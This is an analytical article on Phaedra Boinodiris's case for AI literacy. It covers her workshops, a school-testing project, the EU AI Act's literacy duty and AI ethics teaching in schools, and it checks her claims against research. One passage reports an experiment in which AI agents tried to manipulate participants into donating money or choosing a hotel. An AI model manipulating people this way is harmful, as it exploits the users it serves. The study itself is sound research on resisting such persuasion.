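# Phaedra Boinodiris on AI literacy and AI ethics education

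## Who Phaedra Boinodiris is and why she puts AI literacy first

Phaedra Boinodiris leads the responsible AI practice at IBM Consulting. She argues that AI literacy, which she defines as the ability to understand, use and evaluate artificial intelligence, should be addressed before any other problem in AI ethics. She says bias, invasions of privacy and the other harms of AI will stay unsolved until employees, officials, schoolchildren and the general public know enough about the technology to question it.

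Boinodiris came to the subject through games. She has worked on inclusion in technology since 1999, according to *Phaedra Boinodiris*, a profile by the Kenan Institute at the University of North Carolina, where she earned her first degree and her MBA. She co-founded the website WomenGamers.com and started one of the first US scholarship programmes for women studying game design. At IBM she helped start the company's first programme in serious games, which are games built for training or simulation, and she wrote the book *Serious Games for Business*. She also co-founded the consulting practice she now leads, according to her Computers in Libraries conference biography, *Phaedra Boinodiris*. Outside IBM she co-founded the Future World Alliance, a nonprofit for AI ethics education in schools. In 2025 the governor of North Carolina appointed her to his AI leadership council.

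Her best-known book is *AI for the Rest of Us* (2023). Some of her biographies name her alone as the author, but she wrote it with Beth Rudden, a former IBM distinguished engineer who now runs the software company Bast AI. In March 2025, Rudden and Boinodiris described the book in *AI for the Rest of Us: two years later* as an attempt to convince readers with no technical background that AI needs them. They argue that nurses, firefighters and teachers should help shape AI systems, and that the world needs "a billion more humans who are literate in AI systems". They use the billion as a rallying figure and do not derive it from anything.

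### The definition and the argument

The definition quoted above comes from *AI ethics and governance in 2025*, an interview with Boinodiris on IBM's website (Boinodiris, 2024). Six months earlier, the US education nonprofit Digital Promise had published a longer definition in *AI Literacy*, its framework for schools (Mills, Ruiz and colleagues, 2024). It uses the same three verbs, defining AI literacy as the knowledge and skills that let people "critically understand, evaluate, and use AI systems and tools" and so take part safely in a digital world. The framework adds two core values, human judgment and justice, and describes six practices, including protecting data and judging whether an output is credible. Pupils can learn all six without using an AI tool. Boinodiris's one-line definition includes none of these values or practices, though she covers many of them when she talks at greater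 length. She also stresses finding out who is accountable when a system goes wrong, which is not among the six practices.

Her argument starts with how common AI has become. In the IBM interview, she said that people in all kinds of roles and industries still do not know they are using it. Leading Authorities, a speakers' bureau, makes a similar point in advertising her talk on the book, saying that AI helps make decisions that directly affect people's lives, "yet most understand very little about it".

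People who know they are using AI can still make mistaken assumptions about it. In April 2025 Boinodiris told Kimberly Nevala, host of the podcast Pondering AI, that people without a baseline of literacy will make two large assumptions: that whatever a model tells them is correct, and that some organisation must be accountable for it. Technical knowledge does not correct the second assumption, because a person can know how a chatbot predicts the next word and still have no idea whom to complain to.

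In the IBM interview, Boinodiris said that biased algorithms, data privacy, environmental damage and job losses are all real problems, but concluded that "none of this can be accomplished without an AI-literate world", which for her includes government and schools as well as the workforce. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a regulator can fine a company for a discriminatory lending model even if most borrowers have never heard of machine learning. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that people will rarely report the harm a system does if they don't know it is being used to assess them or assume it must be right, and that institutions nobody alerts will act late or not at all. Boinodiris did not distinguish between these claims, and she cited no survey of what people assume about AI in either interview.

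She called accountability "a very close second", by which she meant having people in funded positions of power who answer for what the models do. On the podcast, she described easy access to AI, combined with a lack of understanding and accountability, as "a dangerous mix".

### Holistic literacy

Boinodiris said on the podcast that by more AI literacy she does not mean more programming lessons. She said that "well over 70%" of the effort in building an AI model goes into choosing data, though most people imagine the work is all coding. Her favourite definition of data is "an artifact of the human experience", because people generate it or build the machines that generate it. People also have "over 180 biases", and a model trained on their data reflects those biases.

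The interview gives no source for either number, and neither deserves much weight. The share of effort that goes into data depends on what counts as effort and who is building the system. A bank that trains a small model on its own loan records may well spend most of its time on the records, while a firm that adapts a finished language model doesn't choose most of the data. Mills and colleagues support her general point, since they describe developers of AI tools choosing which data to use and how to sort and rank it, but they don't estimate how much of the work this takes. The number of biases depends on how finely they are divided, and overlapping labels can inflate the count. Also, not every bias in human reasoning appears in a dataset. Her conclusion doesn't depend on the figures. If selecting data involves judgments about people, then some of the people making those judgments should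 have knowledge beyond programming.

She instead wants people to learn to ask a set of questions about AI systems. Does the data represent the different kinds of people the system will affect? Did they consent to its collection? Do experts in the field think it is the right data for the problem? Is this an appropriate use of AI, and does it give power to the person using it or take power away? She calls the ability to ask these questions holistic literacy, and she thinks philosophers, linguists, lawyers, psychologists and anthropologists should ask them as much as engineers should.

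Boinodiris has a shorter list for people who only use AI. What she calls a critical consumer asks what data lies behind an output, why the system produced it, whether it is right and who is accountable for it. When Nevala asked whether literacy should teach people how AI works or how to work with it, Boinodiris answered "yes and yes", but said people must understand the technology's limits before they can use it critically. She wants museums and libraries, as well as schools, to teach people to question AI in this way. Visitors might learn to ask about data provenance, the record of where data came from and how it was changed. She said users should also know about the energy and water that AI consumes.

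She largely blames universities for the current situation. They teach AI in engineering schools, separately from the humanities, and their graduates build models without having heard of disparate impact, the harm that a neutral-looking practice does to one group more than to others. She told Nevala that engineering schools now have to work with schools of government and philosophy. In the IBM interview, she called ethical AI a socio-technical problem, one whose solution depends on people and institutions as well as engineering. She also argued that mixed teams build more accurate models ("It's not about morality; it's about math"), but gave no measurements to support this.

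Others have independently reached a similar view of AI literacy. In *Students need critical AI literacy*, Angelis (2026), writing at the University of Pittsburgh, objects to universities that treat AI literacy as skill in using the tools and leave out the ability to criticise what AI is doing to society.

### Whether accountability depends on literacy

Boinodiris seems to believe that accountability depends on literacy, though she does not say so outright in either interview. This reading rests on her ranking literacy first and accountability second, and on her remark that nothing else can be accomplished without literacy. She comes closest to saying it in a sentence from chapter 5 of the book, quoted in Rudden and Boinodiris's 2025 essay, which says that once opacity ends "we can hold corporations responsible for their impact". In that sentence, accountability depends on disclosure. Literacy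 matters at the next step, because a disclosed audit report or list of training data is useless if nobody who receives it can read it.

How plausible the claim is depends on whose literacy is meant. If it is citizens' literacy, the idea is that voters and customers will not demand accountability for systems they do not notice or understand. Nevala gave a good example. She declined an optional facial recognition check at an airport, and another traveller told her afterwards that she had not believed anyone could refuse, so the right to do so had been of no use to that traveller.

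Officials and managers, by contrast, need literacy because they have to exercise accountability. Whoever an organisation appoints to answer for its AI must know which models the organisation owns and how to check them. Boinodiris also expects that person to teach everyone else, which takes money and authority. She warns that organisations with the best of intentions can still do harm. In another interview, summarised by the trade outlet Techstrong AI, she traced such harm to poor governance and a lack of literacy.

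Rudden and Boinodiris want organisations that buy AI to make vendors prove that it meets the buyer's standards, and to write spot-check audits into the contract. A purchasing department that cannot tell a meaningful test from a meaningless one will get nothing from such a clause. This is probably the most convincing argument for putting AI literacy first, because the knowledge has an obvious use and only a limited number of people need it.

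A serious objection to the citizens' version is that liability law and audits exist largely to protect people who know nothing about a product. Parents who buy a child's car seat do not need to understand crash mechanics, because the manufacturer is liable if the seat is defective and a testing body has checked the design before it reaches the shop. It is hard to see why AI should be different in principle. Auditors, judges and regulators would still need expertise, but that is a much smaller requirement than an AI-literate world. The public would also need to know about protections that work only if someone invokes them, like the airport opt-out, though one could take that as a reason to write fewer opt-outs and more rules that apply by default.

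A second worry is that if better-informed users are the remedy for bad AI, a company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice can blame the user for not checking it. Nevala came close to this point when she asked whether consumers can reasonably be expected to protect themselves. Boinodiris replied, "I think that is the question", and went on to talk about how fast education could change, but she did not say what the public is owed in the meantime.

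Her wider programme, though, weakens the charge that she shifts the burden to users. She wants organisations to give named people the money and power to answer for their models, and she told IBM that Europe could show the world how to certify third-party auditors who would hold organisations to account. On the podcast she added whistleblower protections for staff who fear for their jobs. None of these measures requires the person harmed to understand AI. They therefore also weaken the claim that literacy must come first, since a government could set up certified auditors next year without waiting for the public to become more AI literate.

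AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a person's behalf, make it even harder to defend putting AI literacy first. Boinodiris pointed out to Nevala that an agent may take its input from another model, with fewer humans in the loop and less chance of oversight. Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's Muse agent, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). A critical consumer examines an output before relying on it, but it may be too late to do so once an agent has sent the email or made the purchase. When she discussed agents, Boinodiris herself spoke of accountability and of governance, which is the rules, roles and checks an organisation uses to control its AI.

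### What literacy does to adults' judgment

AI literacy supports Boinodiris's argument less if it does not make people more critical. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether it does is mixed, partly because researchers mean different things by "literacy". Some test what people know about AI, and others ask people how much they think they know.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested people's knowledge of AI and found across seven studies that those who knew less were generally keener to use it. In one study, 234 US undergraduates took a 25-question test and then rated how far they would let a chatbot write their assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submit its text as written). Each additional correct answer went with a rating about 0.05 lower, or roughly half a point for ten more correct answers. Tully and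 colleagues argue that people who do not know how a machine can write a poem are more likely to find it magical and feel awe when it does, which makes them want to use it. For tasks that do not seem to call for human qualities, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it.

This partly supports Boinodiris. Tully and colleagues even suggest that companies aim their marketing at consumers who know less about AI, which is close to a business case for the ignorance she wants to cure. But the participants who knew more rated AI as more capable and more ethical than the others did, and feared it less. Knowledge had made them less awed by AI, though that falls short of making them ask who is accountable for it.

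The link with actual use is also narrower than the title suggests. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the one study in the series that measured individuals' past use, with 401 participants, and separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from four other kinds of tool, including image generators and health apps. The link was strong for the other tools, where people who scored one standard deviation higher on literacy had about a third lower odds of having used one. It was weak for writing assistants, and was statistically significant with one set of control variables but not with another. Both papers are correlational, so neither establishes that teaching people about AI would change what they use.

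Overconfidence is a more direct problem for the critical consumer. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 US adults 18 short silent videos each, half of them AI-generated, and asked them to identify which were AI-generated. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Those who rated their own AI literacy higher did better at the task, but they overrated themselves on all three of the study's measures: how many videos they would get right, how they compared with other people, and how sure they were of each answer. This finding is partly circular, because the literacy scale consisted of three self-rated items about detecting AI-generated content, so anyone inclined to think highly of their own detection ability would score high on both literacy and confidence.

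A study led from Aalto University in Finland, *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), had similar results. It examined how well people judge their own performance when they work with ChatGPT. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), the first sample of 246 people scored about 3 points higher but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. WBUR (2026), a Boston public radio station, reported that people with higher AI literacy assessed themselves less accurately. Such results may depend on asking people to grade themselves. Among the school students in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), self-reported AI literacy predicted neither behaviour nor performance.

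The best evidence for Boinodiris's view comes from a randomised experiment, because the researchers did the teaching themselves. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) assigned 274 US adults either to watch a video on the history of AI or to play through a tutorial as a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Players predicted the next word, imitated model answers and picked the response that a reward system would score highest, and they saw examples of stereotyping and manipulation. An AI agent then tried to get each participant to donate to a children's charity, give money for no stated cause, or choose a particular hotel. The odds that the agent succeeded were 42% lower among those who had done the tutorial. (This is a reduction in odds, not probability, so it does not mean 42% fewer people gave in.) The result was only narrowly statistically significant,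 with a 95% confidence interval running from 4% to 65% lower.

Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, so a general loss of trust does not explain the difference. It is less clear whether the tutorial taught discernment. Success rates fell for both the charity and the agent with no cause to offer, and turning down a legitimate appeal is not obviously better judgment. Among people the agents persuaded, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the dubious agent. This is consistent with discernment, but the subgroups were small. Participants also met the agent soon after the tutorial, so the experiment does not show whether the effect would last a week.

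## Training employees: a police department and a school-testing project

Boinodiris also prefers to teach adults through exercises. On Pondering AI, she said that she trains a client's staff by putting them in teams that mix disciplines and include experts in the client's field, rather than telling them to read a book or watch videos. Each team works through a use of AI that the client cares about. She warns clients that the social part of a socio-technical problem is the hardest, so most of the effort will go into the organisation's culture.

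### The five-step workshop

Each team answers five questions:

1. Does this use of AI fit the organisation's strategy or mission?
2. What effects will it have? The team lists the main intended effect, then the secondary benefits, then the unintended effects that could do harm.
3. Given those possible harms, which principles or human values must the model reflect?
4. What must the model itself do to reflect them? These are the functional requirements.
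5. What must the systems around the model do? Boinodiris calls these non-functional requirements. Software engineers more often use that term for qualities such as speed and reliability.

In the last two steps, teams turn a principle like fairness into requirements that a purchasing department can write into a contract. Boinodiris asks them what they would expect a vendor to build to meet that principle, given how risky the use is.

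One of Boinodiris's recent clients was "a very large police department", which she did not name. Its officers and social workers were experts in their own work but had not realised how much that expertise mattered to the AI models the department would use. She said people like them usually see it once they start writing requirements, when they think, "oh crap, I really belong here". An experienced officer knows, for example, that arrest records partly reflect where the police choose to patrol, which a programmer might miss (this example is not hers). Boinodiris did not say which models the department was considering, or whether it changed, bought or rejected any of them after the training, so it is unclear whether the staff influenced its decisions.

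Nevala asked her for a striking case in which this work had led an organisation to change or drop a product. Boinodiris answered, "All the time, with every single one of these engagements", and gave the example of a California company that wanted to use AI to make educational tests fairer. She said standard tests disadvantage some pupils, including those who are neurodivergent, come from another culture or did not grow up speaking English. The company's think tank chose kindness as one of its principles. Boinodiris did not describe any change to a product or give data on results.

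### Working through the school-testing case

She did not name this client either, but it is almost certainly Smarter Balanced, a California-based public consortium that supplies tests to US states. In January 2024 it announced a project with IBM Consulting, with Boinodiris as an adviser, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Smarter Balanced Unveils Initiative with IBM Consulting* (2024). Smarter Balanced's *SmarterAI Think Tank* (2025), which resulted from the project, describes a think tank that drew up "student-centric" principles, including "kind". The document gives enough detail to follow most of the five steps.

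The group chose to use conversational AI for a formal test of English and literacy for sixth graders, who are about 11 or 12. Pupils would talk and write to the AI, which would ask them questions and answer theirs. This use clearly fits the mission of an organisation that makes school tests.

For the second step, the main intended effect was a more equitable and effective test, according to a project release that Publicnow (2024) republished. Secondary benefits included greater efficiency and better data on where schools need resources. Smarter Balanced sorted the possible harms into six categories: bias, mental health, socioeconomic considerations, multilingual learners, cybersecurity and communication problems.

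The third step produced eight principles: fair, secure and robust, helpful, explainable, transparent, agency, growth mindset and kind. Smarter Balanced compared them with six other frameworks and found no equivalent of "kind". Five of the eight, however, came from the existing framework of IBM, the consultant. The group also settled on its principles before it examined the harms, whereas on the podcast Boinodiris described teams working from harms to principles. The order may not matter much, since the group revised its work over several months.

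Boinodiris asked what it would mean to tell a software architect to "go make this model be kind", but she did not give a requirement in reply. Instead, she said that neurodivergent people, and people whose first language is not English, should help decide. Smarter Balanced gave the example of a kind system that gives pupils their results directly, explains how to improve and redirects them when they make a mistake. Participants voted on minimum requirements, but the document does not list the ones they chose.

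The following requirements are therefore illustrations and don't come from Boinodiris or Smarter Balanced. Functional requirements might be that the model repeats a question as often as a pupil asks, without lowering the score, and allows extra time before it treats silence as a missing answer. Non-functional requirements might be that a teacher can stop the test, that a person rescores it if a parent objects, and that pupils who stammer try the system before any state buys it.

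Writing requirements also brings out conflicts that a list of principles can hide. If the AI redirects a pupil who makes a mistake in a formal test, the pupil's later answers partly reflect the help. The scores of two pupils who received different hints may no longer be comparable, so making the test kinder could make it less accurate. Smarter Balanced cites professional standards under which anyone who changes a test to remove barriers must show that its scores are still valid. A testing expert would probably notice this problem sooner than a programmer, which is a good argument for the mixed teams Boinodiris recommends.

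None of this shows that the workshop led to fairer tests. When Smarter Balanced (2025) released the principles that August, Boinodiris called them "a thoughtful starting point". The 2024 announcement also included plans for a trial of generative AI for translating mathematics tests, but the principles document contains no results from it.

### The person who answers for the models

Boinodiris told Nevala that over the previous year or so more organisations had begun to make a named individual accountable for their AI models. The job is large and growing. That person must first get everyone in the organisation to agree on the values its models should reflect, then build an inventory of every model the organisation has bought or is building, with details of each. They must also keep track of current and upcoming regulations.

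She said compliance is not enough because a model can be "lawful but awful". The accountable person has to deal with ethics too, and for that "you've got to be a damn good teacher". Everyone in the organisation needs to learn what its ethics are. Staff who govern models need to learn to audit them, and staff who buy models need to learn to check that a product meets the organisation's standards.

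The job also includes collecting concerns from users and the wider community. Boinodiris said staff need psychological safety, meaning they can object to a model without fear of the consequences. The whistleblower protections she proposed are one way to provide it. Without that safety, training may achieve little, because a social worker who has learned to spot a harmful model could be too afraid to report it.

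If the accountable person has to do this much teaching, then appointing one also makes the staff more literate in AI. Boinodiris holds that literacy comes first, but in that case literacy and accountability depend on each other. One knowledgeable person with money and authority can start the process, which suggests that an employer should begin by appointing that person, even if most of its staff know very little about AI.

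Small organisations may not be able to afford such an appointment. Boinodiris was encouraged that more US states are setting up centres of excellence for responsible AI, which bring together government agencies, universities, companies and nonprofits. She valued the centres mainly as a sign that these groups were working together. The centres might also let small public bodies share expertise that none could afford alone, though she did not propose this.

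### The 85% claim and IBM's commercial interest

To explain why businesses should care about this, Boinodiris told Nevala that 85% of AI projects fail because nobody ties the investment to the organisation's mission, the organisation lacks skills, or people do not trust the models. She did not name a source, but the number probably comes from a press release in which the research firm Gartner (2018) predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or the teams managing them. Many articles reported this prediction as a failure rate, according to Packt's *Avoiding AI failure*.

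Gartner's sentence was a forecast, not a measurement. It also concerned wrong results, and a project can produce some wrong results without failing. The original wording suits Boinodiris better than her version, because it attributes the wrong results to bias, her main subject. Gartner (2022) later surveyed executives and found that, on average, 54% of AI projects went from pilot to production. In the same survey, 72% of executives said they had or could find the AI talent they needed, which counts against her second reason, at least for specialists.

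More recent surveys measure the benefits of AI. *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) cites a 2026 McKinsey survey in which 80% of private-sector workers said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% saw a positive effect on their organisation's earnings. The 37% is a better figure to quote than the 85% failure rate, but it doesn't mean that 63% of projects failed, because a project can save time or improve a service without visibly raising profits. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also reports productivity gains in a survey of nearly 750 executives, though the gains varied between sectors. Nobody can check Boinodiris's prediction that the 85% would go "way, way down" once more people had a seat at the table, because there is no measured starting point.

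IBM profits when companies believe AI is hard to get right. It sells consulting on AI governance and watsonx.governance, a product for managing and monitoring AI models. Its website shows the 2024 interview with Boinodiris alongside offers for both, including help to "Prepare for the EU AI Act". She leads a practice that sells this kind of help, and Smarter Balanced was a client.

Her claim that the workshops succeed every time warrants scepticism, since the only public accounts of them come from the seller and a satisfied client. An alarming, unsourced statistic about failed projects warrants equal caution. Her commercial interest does not make the argument wrong. An organisation can ask the five questions without paying IBM, which gave the exercise for listing effects to an open-source community, according to the release republished by Publicnow. Her claim that culture is harder than technology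 also does little to sell software, although it suits a consulting business well.

### What training employees get

A PwC survey of 49,364 workers in 48 countries and regions found that 64% used AI at work in 2026, up 10 percentage points from a year earlier, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI use is up, but worker training is falling behind* (2026). Over the same period, the share who said they had the learning and development resources they needed fell from 59% to 51%. This question covered training in general, so it does not show that AI training declined. In *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace*, Hashim, Kosar and van der Klaauw (2026) asked a representative sample in the United States about AI specifically and found that a significant share of employers did not yet provide AI tools or training in how to use them.

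Employees need to know what their employer permits as well as how AI works. InnovateUS, which trains public-sector workers, collected more than 106,000 survey responses from people about to take its courses. Blake reported that 51% had never used generative AI, and that 19% of that group did not know whether they were allowed to use it at work. The 51% may not hold for public workers generally, because people who sign up for a course may have less experience than their colleagues. Employees will not learn what their employer permits from a lesson on how AI works, so someone with authority has to make the rule and tell them about it.

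Where employers do provide training, it often has a different aim from Boinodiris's. Canadian HR Reporter found, for example, that the cybersecurity company Sophos has a module that teaches staff to spend less time in meetings by using AI summaries and video recaps. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro et al., 2026), a trial registered in May, will test whether nudges and training increase AI use among employees of a large company who have access to it but have not made it part of their work. Such training may well be useful, but people can use a tool more without getting better at questioning it.

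Some evidence suggests that practical exercises teach people more than passive instruction does. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, adults who acted as a language model scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale afterwards, compared with 51.4 for those who watched a video. The largest gain was in data literacy, the area Boinodiris stresses most. The groups barely differed on the AI ethics item (6.01 and 5.97), perhaps because both already scored higher there than on the other items. This is only indirect support, because the participants were not a company's employees and the exercise was not her workshop.

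Employers would need a suitable test to know whether such a workshop works. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), a study with US Navy funding, found that widely used AI literacy tests may not match the practical skills people need to make decisions with AI. It recommends testing people with realistic scenarios from their own field. The police department, for example, could give officers a flawed proposal for a new model before and after the training and count how many flaws they find.

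### The AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the EU AI Act

Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but the European Union has since weakened this duty. Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025, and national authorities were due to start enforcing it on 3 August 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*.

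In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing the direct duty on these organisations and having the Commission and member states encourage literacy. The European Parliament rejected this in March 2026 and proposed a duty to "support" literacy instead (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The final text, which largely follows Parliament's wording, took effect on 27 July 2026, a week before enforcement was due to begin.

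Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. Organisations must consider what these people already know, where they will use the system and whom they will use it on, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. Lawmakers gave the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change, and wrote that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law requires it.

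In December 2024, Boinodiris hoped that the EU would show the world "holistic approaches to AI literacy". The amended article still requires employers to do something about AI literacy, but does not hold them responsible for whether it works. A company could plausibly comply by using the kind of video course she rejects, provided the course suited its staff and the systems they use. Cabral (2025) pointed out that the AI Act set no fine for breaching even the stricter original article, which left the authorities with only non-financial powers under the Act.

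## Teaching AI ethics in schools and universities: the Future World Alliance

Training at work reaches people only once they have an employer, and Boinodiris wants them to start questioning AI as children. Her main project for this is the Future World Alliance, a US charity she co-founded. Its purpose is "curating K-12 education in AI ethics", according to her speaker biography at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation. (K-12 is American schooling from kindergarten to the end of high school.)

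Curating teaching material means choosing it, checking it and passing it on to teachers, which is less work than drafting lessons, trying them out on pupils and revising the ones that fail. A more recent biography, in NCSSM's *Ethics & Leadership Conference*, describes the Alliance as "dedicated to bringing AI ethics curriculum into K-12 classrooms". (NCSSM is the North Carolina School of Science and Mathematics, a public high school.) Neither wording implies that the Alliance writes lessons itself, and it is unclear which lessons it has brought into which classrooms.

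Ross Smith, another co-founder, leads customer support work at Microsoft, according to KMWorld's *Connect with Ross Smith*. He and Boinodiris are studying for PhDs at University College Dublin's SMARTlab. She is researching AI and ethics. He is researching automation and the workers it displaces, and he co-founded the Alliance to further that work. Their biographies don't say when the Alliance was founded, but it was active by August 2024.

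No tax return from the Alliance appears to be public. This would be normal for a small charity, because US nonprofits that usually take in $50,000 a year or less can file a short electronic notice, Form 990-N, instead of a full return. The news organisation ProPublica omits these notices from its widely used database of nonprofit tax returns.

### Panels and online sessions

The Alliance's best-documented activity is a series of online panels called "AI Revolution: An #EthicsQuest across Disciplines". The Alliance hosted the series with NC State University's chapter of the Grand Challenge Scholars Program, a programme for engineering students. Ishita Pai Raikar, one of its scholars, planned the series. Cal Poly's *AI Ethics Panel Series*, a notice from August 2024, invited people of any age to monthly Zoom panels until February. Each panel would have three experts, such as teachers, researchers,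 legislators or entrepreneurs.

More than 25 groups endorsed the series, and a network of over 100 universities helped to promote it. The list of collaborators is less varied than it looks, because three of them partly consist of the same two people. These three are the Alliance, the team that wrote *AI for the Rest of Us*, which included Boinodiris, and the team that wrote *AI Revolution in Customer Service and Support*, which included Smith.

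The panels were a sensible response to Boinodiris's complaint that universities teach AI separately from the humanities. They could not do much to change that separation, because engineering students could skip every panel and still graduate. Cal Poly published its notice before the series began, so it does not show how many people attended or whether most of them were engineers.

The Alliance also runs online sessions, mainly for educators. In one, *Teaching the AI-Native Generation*, Joya Scarlata, director of marketing at InterraIT, introduced an "AI Literacy Pyramid". The pyramid is meant to take learners from awareness of AI to solving practical problems with it, and then to strategic reasoning. Scarlata aimed to move them "beyond basic prompting" towards critical thinking and responsible collaboration with AI. The Alliance's listing gives no date, but the session had taken place by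 the end of April 2026.

The listing does not set out the pyramid's levels, but a separate pyramid from Barnard College in New York shows how such a model can work. EDUCAUSE Review's *A Framework for AI Literacy* lists its four levels as understanding AI, using and applying it, analysing and evaluating it, and creating it. Boinodiris would agree with putting understanding first. But her questions about consent and power don't fit well on a level above use, because people should ask them before they use a system. The questions also apply to systems most people will never use, such as software a police department buys.

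The Alliance has advertised at least five other sessions:

- *What we learned from our AI-Empowered Hackathon* was about teaching students to use generative AI through a short competition. One of the speakers, James Barrood, sits on the Alliance's board.
- *Machines Move Fast. Humanity Matters More* connected responsible use of AI with social and emotional learning. The speaker, Holly Kelly, works in school improvement in Illinois.
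- *The future of education isn't artificial intelligence, it's authentic intelligence* encouraged teachers to hand over draining administrative work to AI.
- *Reinventing Learning & Workflows with AI* was mostly about corporate training.
- *Power Tools Are Loud—Craft Leads* was about the human judgment and skill that people bring to AI tools.

None of the six descriptions mentions bias, privacy, consent or accountability, though advertisements leave a lot out and some of the speakers may well have discussed these subjects. Even so, the sessions seem to have been at least as much about helping adults use AI as about teaching children to question it, which departs noticeably from the Alliance's stated purpose.

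No public record shows how many teachers or pupils the Alliance has reached, or what any pupil learned from it. It may have done useful work that nobody wrote down. For now, it is evidence of what Boinodiris wants schools to do, but not of whether her approach works.

### Her own teaching

Boinodiris has also spoken to school students herself. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, she gave a keynote at NCSSM's ethics conference, which is open to pupils in grades 9 to 12 (roughly ages 14 to 18) from across North Carolina. According to Class Central's listing for the recording, *Ethics and Leadership in AI*, the talk covered bias in data, privacy, the effect of AI on jobs and skills, and the teaching of cognitive bias, the systematic errors people make in their own reasoning.

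NCSSM again listed Boinodiris as a speaker for the November 2026 conference. The school's *Mind and Machine* invited students to the event, telling them they didn't need to write code to influence what AI does. This is very close to her own view, although a one-day event can only introduce it.

Her university roles are mostly advisory. NCSSM's biography of her for the 2020 conference listed her as an adjunct professor at NC State, a board member of the university's executive education programme and a member of the governor's COVID taskforce on education. Her 2026 biography lists only advisory roles at NC State, in executive education and a programme for women in technology. It is not clear what she taught as an adjunct or whether she still holds the post. According to both biographies, she started IBM's first K-12 programme.

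### What an AI ethics lesson can look like

Other organisations have already written suitable lessons, so teachers don't have to wait for the Alliance. The MIT Media Lab developed a set of AI ethics activities for middle school and tested them with pupils in roughly grades 5 to 8. The set includes teacher guides and assessments, and most of the activities need no computer, according to Net Literacy's *Play AI bingo with your kids to teach them the fundamentals* (2020).

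A curriculum from MIT's RAISE initiative teaches algorithms, datasets and prediction alongside bias and socio-technical systems. Its *Curriculum Overview* mentions two exercises much like Boinodiris's workshops for employers. In a stakeholder analysis, pupils identify whom a system affects and what each group wants from it. An ethical matrix puts those groups on one side of a grid and values such as fairness or privacy on the other, so pupils can see where the groups' interests conflict. A class could fill one in for a school's plan to mark essays with AI. Pupils might want quick results, teachers might want less marking, and a parent might want a person to read the essay. An empty box would show that nobody had considered, for example, the privacy of pupils who write about their families.

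The University of Pennsylvania's *AI Auditing for High School*, released in November 2025, is even closer to what Boinodiris means by a critical consumer, though it has no connection with her or the Alliance. Pupils audit real AI systems without needing to program, because they can learn a lot about a system by changing its inputs and comparing the outputs.

Suppose a class suspects that an image generator associates some jobs with men. The pupils turn this suspicion into a claim they can test, for example that the system draws surgeons as men more often than it draws nurses as men. They write prompts that differ only in the job, request the same number of pictures for each, and agree in advance how to classify them. After counting and comparing the pictures, they report the results. They will also run into a difficulty of auditing, because a gap between the two jobs does not establish the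 right proportion of men in each. The pictures could match the current workforce or show equal numbers of men and women, and choosing between these is an ethical question rather than a technical one.

An audit like this teaches some of Boinodiris's questions better than others. Pupils can see from a system's outputs whether it represents different kinds of people, but not whether people consented to the use of their photographs or who at the company is responsible for the result. A teacher would need to add a second task, such as finding out where to send the class's report and whether anyone replies.

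### Whether such teaching works

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had already tried auditing with teenagers. In *Learning AI Auditing* (2025), Morales-Navarro and colleagues describe a two-week workshop in which 14 participants, aged 14 and 15, audited the generative AI model behind Effect House, TikTok's tool for making video filters. The researchers also audited the model to check the teenagers' work. The two groups' counts differed slightly, but they reached similar conclusions about how the model changed people's apparent race, gender and age. It was the teenagers' own idea to check for age bias, which professional auditors seldom look for.

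This is encouraging because the study measured what the participants could do, not how they rated their own AI literacy. But it involved only 14 teenagers, with researchers on hand for two weeks, conditions very different from those in an ordinary class of 30. The workshop also had no comparison group, and it did not test what Boinodiris needs to show, that participants go on to question other systems. A better study would teach auditing to some classes and not others, then months later give all of them an unfamiliar system and see which students ask about its data and about who is responsible for it.

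### What teachers and parents think

Even a good curriculum needs teachers who can use it and parents who will accept it. Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026) reports a July 2026 online survey of 1,019 K-12 educators and 1,029 parents, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points for each group. IBM, Boinodiris's employer, paid for the survey. A finding that schools need more training suited IBM's interests, because the company launched a fellowship to train school leaders in responsible AI when it released the results (IBM, 2026).

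In the survey, 83% of educators were confident they were prepared to teach AI literacy, but only 20% said they had received extensive AI training. Their confidence could be justified, since a teacher may not need extensive training to give a few good lessons. It could also reflect the overconfidence that Xue and colleagues found in adults who rated their own AI literacy highly. The sample also included administrators and curriculum specialists, and only 626 of the educators were classroom teachers.

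Educators most often named a lack of training as the obstacle to supporting AI literacy (42%), followed by a shortage of curriculum and materials (34%). Curating materials could help with the shortage. The Alliance's online sessions are probably better used for training, provided they teach educators how to run lessons on AI ethics and not just how to use AI.

Parents were less keen than educators on AI literacy as a subject:

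| View of AI in K-12 education | Parents | Educators |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy should be required | 17% | 23% |
| AI literacy should be an elective or optional subject | 23% | 36% |
| AI can be a useful tool but doesn't need its own class | 32% | 29% |
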